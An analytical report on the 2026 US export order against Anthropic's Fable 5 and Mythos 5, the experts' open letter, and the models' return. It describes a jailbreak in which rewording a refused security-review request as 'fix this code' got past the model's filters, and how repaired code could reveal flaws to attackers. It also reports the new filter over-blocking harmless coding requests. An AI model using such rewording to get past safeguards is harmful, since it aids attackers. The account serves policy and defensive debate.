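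If those tests are accurate, the work the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had only asked the kind of questions defenders ask. The tests are weaker evidence of what the same technique might achieve on harder targets, because strong and weak models alike will find simple flaws. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public.

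The government's strongest argument rested on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said for two months that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for the public, so a way around the filters that blocked them deserved urgent review. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. If the bypass did give access to those stronger skills, then on this view it does not matter that GPT-5.5 could find the same few bugs. Reports based on government sources disagree about how much access the bypass gave. Axios wrote that the researchers had reached "portions" of Mythos, while Fox Business wrote that they had unlocked its full hacking abilities. Officials have published no test results to support either version.

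*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Nobody has made public any evidence for the suspicion, though it would fit the legal basis of the order better than the jailbreak does, since section 744.22 is about foreign military intelligence.

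Lutnick did not detail the security concern in his letter. Nearly a week after the order, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the government had given no official explanation. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done this analysis itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view fairly, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless they reached it only after 12 June or the order was based on something other than the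 safeguards.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, the day security practitioners published the June letter. The first round of talks ended two days later without agreement. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside specialists consider impossible at present. Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

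On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also cleared those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter avoided the problem of nationality by approving whole organisations instead of individuals. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The list had around 100 names, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, about half the number that had used Mythos through Glasswing at the start of the month. Nextgov also reports that the NSA had been using the latest version of Mythos and was affected by the order.

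The version with fewer safeguards came back first, for government-approved users, while the version with more safeguards stayed offline. That makes sense if the concern was who could access the underlying model. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 was in "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

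The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the bypass in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure for the increase. The extra blocking affects defenders and ordinary programmers. Anthropic also says the bypass had involved only routine defensive work. If that is right, the classifier added little security. The government accepted a filter that works nearly all the time against one known technique, much less than the perfect guardrails it had reportedly demanded.

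Anthropic also made several promises about future models:

- Before it releases a model that is a real advance in an area relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help them.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or a pattern of malicious use, it will investigate quickly and notify the government. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before the public does.
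- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of what Anthropic promised continued existing practice. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it says the US government helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic presented the promises as its own commitments, and it is unclear how many of them Lutnick had demanded. But in the letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating.

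### The proposed scale of jailbreak severity

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so someone who gets past them may not have reached anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and classes all those reported for Fable 5 so far as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. An official who hears only that researchers have broken the safeguards cannot tell which kind of jailbreak they found.

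Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Its 30 June proposal would score each one on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
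| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could cause real-world harm. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic said it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

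On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the scale for capability gain, because much weaker models could do the same work. It might score fairly high for ease, since Anthropic had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple. The two sides never agreed on its breadth. The proposal had no weights for combining the four scores and no threshold for when a company should withdraw a model or a government should step in, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about the order of 12 June.

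Capability gain applies the idea of marginal risk to jailbreaks, so it too depends on the baseline, and the same jailbreak will score lower as common tools improve. Anthropic had used the same argument in its own defence. The companies drafting the scale sell AI models or host them for customers, and they would benefit from a standard that makes emergency withdrawals rare. But a rough common scale would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic had no shared terms for discussing the Amazon report.

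### Criticism from Congress

Members of both parties objected to how the department had acted. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about the legal authority, technical evaluations and review process behind the order, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. Kessler told the House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and that "is informed" letters did not require such a review.

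The most detailed criticism came in a letter on 4 August from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democrats. His office published the full text in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers and supported serious action against misuse. They objected to "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions made under powers that Congress had delegated, without keeping Congress informed. They asked nine sets of questions, including how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, whether they would treat developers with similar models alike, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the June order, provided only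 for voluntary review before release, and the senators wanted Congress to put a framework into law.

They also warned that customers who cannot count on American models will turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order. This is weak evidence, because a share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices. Their complaint about procedure is much harder to answer, because Anthropic learned of the threat to its models a few hours before it had to switch them off and had no established way to contest the decision.

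Anthropic's position was close to the senators'. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders. In its 12 June statement, the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Kessler drew a different lesson. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

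## What security experts argued about the June order, and what it changed

Dozens of computer security professionals made the most visible objection to the June order. On 14 June 2026, two days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they published the June letter, titled *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They argued that the order took a valuable tool away from defenders and did little to stop attackers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but there is little public evidence that the letter was the reason.

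### The June letter

Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the AI security startup Corridor and a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. A group that holds public events for breaking AI safeguards helped draft the letter, according to AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*. The signatories asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had issued the order, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls on both models and to commit to an open, scientific and transparent way of assessing AI risks in future.

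The signatories began with seven beliefs, in this order:

1. AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software and to write exploits for them.
2. Anthropic's Mythos-class models are quite good at both tasks.
3. They are not uniquely good, and many signatories use other models for such work every day.
4. Anthropic protected Fable 5 so heavily against offensive use that security people joked about it on launch day.
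5. Programmers and security teams need AI to find and fix flaws, in old code as well as new, before adversaries do.
6. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, and the Chinese government probably has better models that nobody has published.
7. Taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason is dangerous while adversaries are advancing so fast.

The signatories said the Amazon researchers whose work led to the order had only asked a model whether a given piece of code was insecure. They argued that any model that writes secure code must be able to judge this, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. They added that Anthropic was already responding to the research, and concluded that the order had done harm "without any real risk to justify it".

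They did not all agree that governments should regulate AI models, but they wanted the administration to meet four conditions if it did. It should make the rules through a democratic process, base them on scientific evaluations developed with industry and academia, and enforce them transparently and fairly, with time for companies to fix problems. It should also restrict models only as far as public safety requires.

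Lutnick's order clearly did not meet the second and third conditions, since he imposed it by private letter and gave Anthropic only hours to react. In his interview with Hendrix, Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule it broke and what it must do to fly again, but Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, made a similar point in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, writing that people should talk more about the lack of any rules for turning such a model off than about how this one went offline. The complaint is fair, but aviation regulators have had decades to write their rules. An official who thinks a new model is dangerous may have to act before any rules exist, so the lack of a standard doesn't settle whether officials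 were right to act.

### Who signed it

The number of signatures rose from over 40 on the evening of 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) to nearly 150 by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Poireault's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported 54 on the morning of 15 June. That afternoon, Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reported about 100, and Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (2026) reported more than 100.

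SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* found at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives among the 126 names then on the list. Some signatories, such as Zoom's head of security, Sandra McLeod, mainly protect their own employers. Others were academics, including the computer scientist Matt Bishop of the University of California, Davis, and the law professor Anupam Chander of Georgetown. Another signatory, Vinh Nguyen, had been the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

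Many others sell security products or services. Joe Levy runs Sophos, Feross Aboukhadijeh runs Socket and Anthony Bettini runs VulnCheck. Chris Wysopal co-founded Veracode, and Stamos's colleague Jack Cable is the chief executive of Corridor. Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities. Abhishek Arya is an engineer at Google, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. People at such companies work with the models, so they know what the models can do and have something to lose when a government takes one away. The signatories listed their employers for reference and did not claim to speak for them.

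A more serious weakness is that almost none of them had seen the evidence. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper, and that her colleagues had signed without reading it. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, according to Axios, and Anthropic had published its own account on 12 June. The signatories partly acknowledged this limit by introducing their claims about the research as "our understanding". The 150 signatures are good evidence that defenders valued these models, but they add little to Moussouris's review as evidence of what the Amazon researchers had done.

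### What Moussouris found in the Amazon paper

Anthropic privately gave Moussouris the paper and asked for her opinion, apparently before the order arrived. She was well qualified to give one. She created the first bug bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic had chosen her, and outsiders could not check her reading against the paper because it was unpublished.

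*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, her June 2026 Luta Security essay, describes the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and added new code containing flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 complied. The researchers turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several more steps, some done by hand.

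Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. She also argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at defence, because a model must find a flaw before repairing it. A filter can easily refuse requests to look for security problems, but not requests to fix code, which programmers make constantly. She expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, and US export controls could not reach those.

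She was right that a filter cannot reliably tell the two uses apart, but that does not make the behaviour only defensive. Kahn pointed out that an attacker could use the same process to spot vulnerabilities. Most people who ask for a repaired version of a program want it for defence, but an attacker who has the source code can compare the repaired version with the original and see from the changed lines where the flaw was. If the owner has not yet made the same repair, the attacker then knows which flaw to exploit.

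The better argument for her side is that an attacker would still have had much more to do. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", a short piece of code showing that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn such pieces into a fully autonomous attack. Mythos can search a huge program such as the Linux kernel for hours, find many flaws and write exploits that combine them. Stamos said Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this. He also said that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would do what the researchers got Fable 5 to do, and that no trick would be needed because those models had no comparable filter.

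Anthropic's published tests on weaker models covered only the flaws in the Amazon paper, so they did not show what the same technique could do against harder targets. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a better test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Researchers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not. One group would attack it with Fable 5 and the "fix this code" technique, without knowing where the flaw was, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the first group did no better, as Mowshowitz expected, the bypass would not have given attackers anything important.

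### The case for the order

David Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. He found it "difficult to fathom" how the company could then call a bypass of its safeguards "not 'serious'" (New Kerala, 2026). It is reasonable to hold a developer to its own description of the danger, even if its competitors have no such safeguards.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust. Several people said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of Trump's new executive order on AI. A voluntary system depends on companies acting on warnings. If Anthropic ignored one, the government had a reason to compel it that had little to do with how Fable 5 compared with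 GPT-5.5, and the June letter hardly addresses that reason. Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything.

Another argument is that a broken safeguard matters even if nobody has come to harm. Mowshowitz compared this to a bear that escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, where the keepers still have to worry about the cage. He accepts this reasoning for many AI incidents but not this one, because he thinks the model worked as Anthropic intended. But by Anthropic's own account, the Amazon technique got into the safety margin of its filters, so a barrier failed, though perhaps only the outermost one. Officials had another reason to doubt Anthropic's controls. Tom's Hardware reports that in April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model.

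AI Village agreed that governments have a right to regulate their companies and that determined attackers can get past any model's guardrails. But it argued that this is a limitation of the whole technology, so a rule requiring perfect resistance would be impossible to apply consistently. That is a good reply to officials who reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, but it is less convincing against a rule that treats the most capable model more strictly than the rest.

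Whether Mythos was the most capable model therefore matters, and the letter is weakest on this point. Stamos told Hendrix two days later that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding flaws and especially good at writing working exploits. Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above every other model at both tasks. The signatories' claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" is plausible for the simple tasks in the Amazon paper but doubtful for Mythos 5 itself, which they also wanted the government to release from the controls.

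Security researcher Bruce Schneier gave the claim some support in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, saying that smaller, cheaper open models can match Mythos and Fable with more sophisticated prompting. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine completely with ransomware. But such prompting takes skill. Schneier and Jenkins can get more out of a weak model than most criminals can, and a model that needs less guidance gives more people the ability to attack.

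Few independent experts defended the order in public. Codenotary, a security software company, did so in *Why the U.S. Government Was Right to Suspend Anthropic's Mythos 5*. One of its products monitors what AI agents do on a customer's machine, so the company gains from concern about AI. William Wright, who heads Closed Door Security and did not sign the letter, took a middle position. Poireault quotes him as saying that the government's reaction suggested the worries about jailbreaks were real, but that the abrupt cut-off created chaos. His first point assumes that officials had good reasons. Specialists inside the NSA and other agencies could not easily join a public argument, so we cannot infer from the shortage of outside defenders what people with access to secret evidence thought.

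### Did the signatories contradict themselves?

Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, made the sharpest attack on the letter in flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*. In April the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had published a paper on how companies could become "Mythos-ready". It warned that AI-driven attacks were the new normal, that attackers gained more than defenders, and that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk to hours. Nine weeks later, the June letter described Mythos-class models as good but not unique, and the behaviour in the Amazon paper as defensive.

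Ottenheimer found four people named on both documents. Gadi Evron led the April paper, Rich Mogull co-wrote it, and Moussouris and Joshua Saxe contributed. Ottenheimer accused the industry of changing its story to suit its sales, calling a model frightening to sell training and consulting, then harmless to argue against export controls.

This charge is partly right. Naming an era after one company's model in April is hard to reconcile with calling that model nothing special in June. The signatories also can't say that other models caught up in the meantime, because they wrote that AI had been finding flaws at superhuman levels since the previous year. But someone can consistently believe that AI has transformed hacking and that restricting one model won't help. The first belief in the letter is that AI has made flaws much easier to find and exploit, and Ottenheimer himself acknowledges that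 the April paper made some allowance for other models. Four people are also a small part of the nearly 150 who eventually signed.

In flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, he also criticised the government, calling its order incoherent because it named one company instead of covering every model with the same ability. CyberScoop noted that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and repairs vulnerabilities.

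Zack Korman, who co-founded the AI security startup Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other", according to SC Media. He also noted that lifting the order would not give most defenders access to Mythos's hacking skills, since only members of Project Glasswing could use it. He is right about this, and it makes the phrase "taken the best models away from defenders" misleading for anyone outside that group. The most obvious contradiction is between two of the letter's main claims, because if other models are nearly as good as Fable 5, a ban takes little away from defenders as well as attackers.

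### Who loses more from a ban

A small calculation shows what the signatories need to assume. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. In a month, a team with the best model finds 80 of them and a team with the second-best model finds 75. Attackers and defenders search independently, and defenders repair everything they find in time. A flaw is open to attack if attackers find it and defenders miss it, so on average:

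open flaws = 100 × share that attackers find × share that defenders miss

If everyone uses the best model, 100 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 16 flaws are open to attack. If a ban moves everyone to the second-best model, the number rises to 100 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19, because attackers find only a sixteenth fewer flaws while defenders miss a quarter more. This small increase depends on the models finding more than half of all flaws. If they found 40 and 35 flaws instead, the ban would reduce the number open to attack from 24 to about 23. A ban is nearly pointless when the models are almost equal, but their similarity alone does not make it dangerous.

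Other assumptions change the result much more:

| Assumption | Open flaws before the ban | Open flaws after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from the best model to the second-best | 16 | 19 |
| Attackers already used the second-best model, so only defenders have to switch | 15 | 19 |
| As in the row above, but the sudden switch also cuts the defenders' finds to 60 | 15 | 30 |
| The second-best model finds only 40 flaws; attackers lose the best model and approved defenders keep it | 16 | 8 |

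The second row covers attackers who can use any model. If Fable 5's filters worked, these attackers had little reason to use it for hacking, so they lost nothing from the ban. This fits the signatories' view of China but conflicts with their joke about the filters. Before the ban, defenders already got answers from the older Opus 4.8 on tasks the filters blocked, so they lost Fable 5 only for the work its filters allowed, such as ordinary programming and repairs.

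Disruption is the largest effect of withdrawing a model. Stamos told Hendrix that the sudden loss of an established model such as Opus 4.8 would make company systems fail around the world, because few customers have tested a replacement. In the same interview, he said it was lucky that Fable 5 had been available so briefly, since hardly anyone had come to depend on it. His argument is strong against withdrawing established models without warning, but it applies only weakly to Fable 5. Companies with access to Mythos had more to lose. Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, said in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces that many of these companies were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences when the order interrupted them.

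Defenders also have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If a program has five serious flaws and each has a 15 percent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56 percent. If the chance for each flaw rises to 19 percent, as in the second row, the chance for the program rises to about 65 percent, a larger increase than for any single flaw. In a program with 100 flaws, however, the attacker almost certainly gets in either way. The assumption that an attacker needs only one flaw therefore helps the signatories' case for well-maintained software, but hardly at all for neglected software.

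The last row is the best case for the government. It requires a model that is far ahead of its competitors, and a way to take it from attackers while trusted defenders keep it. The 12 June order did not meet the second condition, because approved Mythos users also lost access. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei told Lutnick the order meant Anthropic could not have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June came closer to the last row. But defenders who are not on the approved list would also have to use the model that finds 40 flaws, and for them the formula gives 24 open flaws instead of 16.

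The calculation does not account for how often two teams with the same model will find the same flaws. Defenders who search first with the attackers' tools can therefore fix many of the flaws that attackers would use. This is a reason to give defenders whatever attackers have, but it has little bearing on a model that attackers cannot get.

The signatories' conclusion follows if attackers did not depend on these models and the order seriously disrupted defensive work. The first assumption is likely true for Fable 5. No one has published a measurement of how much the order disrupted defensive work.

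### What the letter changed

The signatories got their first request 16 days after they published their June letter. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to the department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments. Neither explanation, as reported, mentions the signatories' letter.

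The timing also doesn't suggest that the letter influenced the outcome. On 13 June, the day before the letter, Sacks had said that the administration wanted Fable 5 back once Anthropic had patched it. On 16 June Stamos suggested that officials treat Anthropic's small changes to its filters as a victory and lift the order. Something like this happened two weeks later, but Sacks had already described it before anyone signed the letter. By 16 June the letter had nearly 150 signatures, and the first round of talks in Washington still ended without agreement. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore access and create a joint framework for judging jailbreaks, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic's negotiations, new filter and promises explain the outcome well enough without the letter.

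The terms of the return are stronger evidence against the letter's influence. The signatories had argued that the behaviour in the Amazon paper should not count as offensive. If officials had accepted this, they could have lifted the order without asking for a fix. Instead, Anthropic worked with the government on a filter that blocks that behaviour.

The second request, for an open and scientific process, had not succeeded by mid-July. At the House hearing where he defended the order, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security said he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. But S&P Global reported that when a Republican member suggested Congress scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

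The signatories' arguments are easiest to recognise in Congress. On 18 June four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve sets of questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to one model or also present in others, including open-weight ones, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department would make general rules through public consultation. These questions closely resemble the signatories' letter of 14 June. The members mentioned "discussions with relevant experts" but did not name that letter, and the ideas may have come from Anthropic, which had made the same main points in its statement of 12 June. The members asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some organisations. Pressure from Congress may have contributed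 to that decision, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as reviewer may have made officials harder to persuade. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her had made matters worse. According to Kahn, the source added that it had not helped when Chris Krebs vouched for her analysis. Trump had fired Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency after the 2020 election. Sacks denied that Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the government had played any role. The source's account is weak evidence, and Moussouris's politics have no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly. But a company that wants to persuade officials would do better to pick a reviewer they already trust, or to let them choose one.

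Anthropic also opened a programme that rewards outside researchers for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. This fits the signatories' view that research like Amazon's should lead to continuous improvement instead of bans. But such programmes are standard in the software industry, and Anthropic did not attribute this one to the letter.

### The stricter filters

Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, was not satisfied with the return of Fable 5. In her July essay comparing the order with the old encryption rules, she wrote that the new filters had done what she predicted in June. Fable 5 now passed more requests for coding and debugging, the daily work of defence, to Opus 4.8. Most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would have to put up with the filters, while attackers could carry on using open-weight and foreign models. She also expected every American developer to adopt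 oversensitive filters for fear of receiving an order of its own.

Anthropic's admission that the new filter blocks more harmless requests partly confirms this. Some users complained within days that coding was more restricted, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The model behind the filter can still find the same flaws, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* explains. An attacker may still get through by rewording a request, which a programmer with an honest request is less likely to try.

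The defenders' loss is harder to measure without a figure for the extra blocking. Moussouris's argument in June also weakens her complaint in July. She and Stamos had said that Opus and other models could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. If that is right, a defender whose simple repair request goes to Opus 4.8 should get a similar answer. The loss is greater on difficult problems, where Fable 5 may be clearly better, and for people whose work suffers from the interruptions. In July, defenders were better off than when both models were offline, but somewhat worse off than in the first three days after the launch.

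Her prediction about other companies is plausible, given that Kessler had reminded them of the tools he could use, but she offered no example. She wanted developers to drop the filters most likely to obstruct defenders, while keeping other safeguards, and to give far more defenders access to the strongest models.

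## Government review before release: the June 2026 executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump had taken a milder approach than the 12 June order in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. It invited AI companies to submit their most capable models for pre-release review, meaning government testing before a model becomes widely available, but companies could decline. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and released the model to the public 13 days later than planned.

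### What the executive order provides for

The government was already testing some AI models before Trump's order. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing group, examine models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order added an official category of model, a classified test and a time limit.

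*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, concerns any "covered frontier model", a category based solely on hacking ability. Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

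In the same 60 days, the three departments had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. An abandoned draft had allowed 90 days, according to The Washington Times (2026). Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe them instead as the last 30 days before public release.

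A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet this definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models should "be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance. The section therefore creates no licensing power, but departments can still use the powers they already had, so it is narrower than the bar on licensing that a White House official later described. Another clause expressly preserves those powers, which include the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later. The order also creates no rights that can be enforced in court, so a company that thinks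 officials have turned voluntary review into a licence cannot sue under it.

Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. That may be right as law, but Commerce did cite a statute for the June order, and when a company agrees to a request, a court has no order to strike down.

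### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the document with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not publish it.

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings and cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Several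 officials would share the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and escape review, and a detailed list of dangerous skills might help attackers. Neither reason justifies keeping the procedure secret, including who decides, by when, and how a company can object. Trump's order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

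Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable federal AI rules, wrote that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", according to Fortune (2026). Semafor also reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published, and notes that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

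These requests had not succeeded by 13 October, when Conner listed open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. These gaps make it hard to say how well the framework has worked. OpenAI began a phased rollout of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A phased launch would fit the framework, but companies also stage launches for their own reasons.

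### How OpenAI held back GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

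OpenAI complied on 26 June, the same day the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations. About 20 partners got access to GPT-5.6. In its blog post, OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted names, officials gave feedback, and customers needed clearance to get access.

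The preview covered three models that differ in ability and price, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Terra as competitive with the already available GPT-5.5 at half the price. Holding Terra back therefore looks hard to justify by marginal risk, the harm it would add to what existing tools allow. However, OpenAI also reported that all three models improved strongly in hacking skills when they had more time to reason, which complicates this argument.

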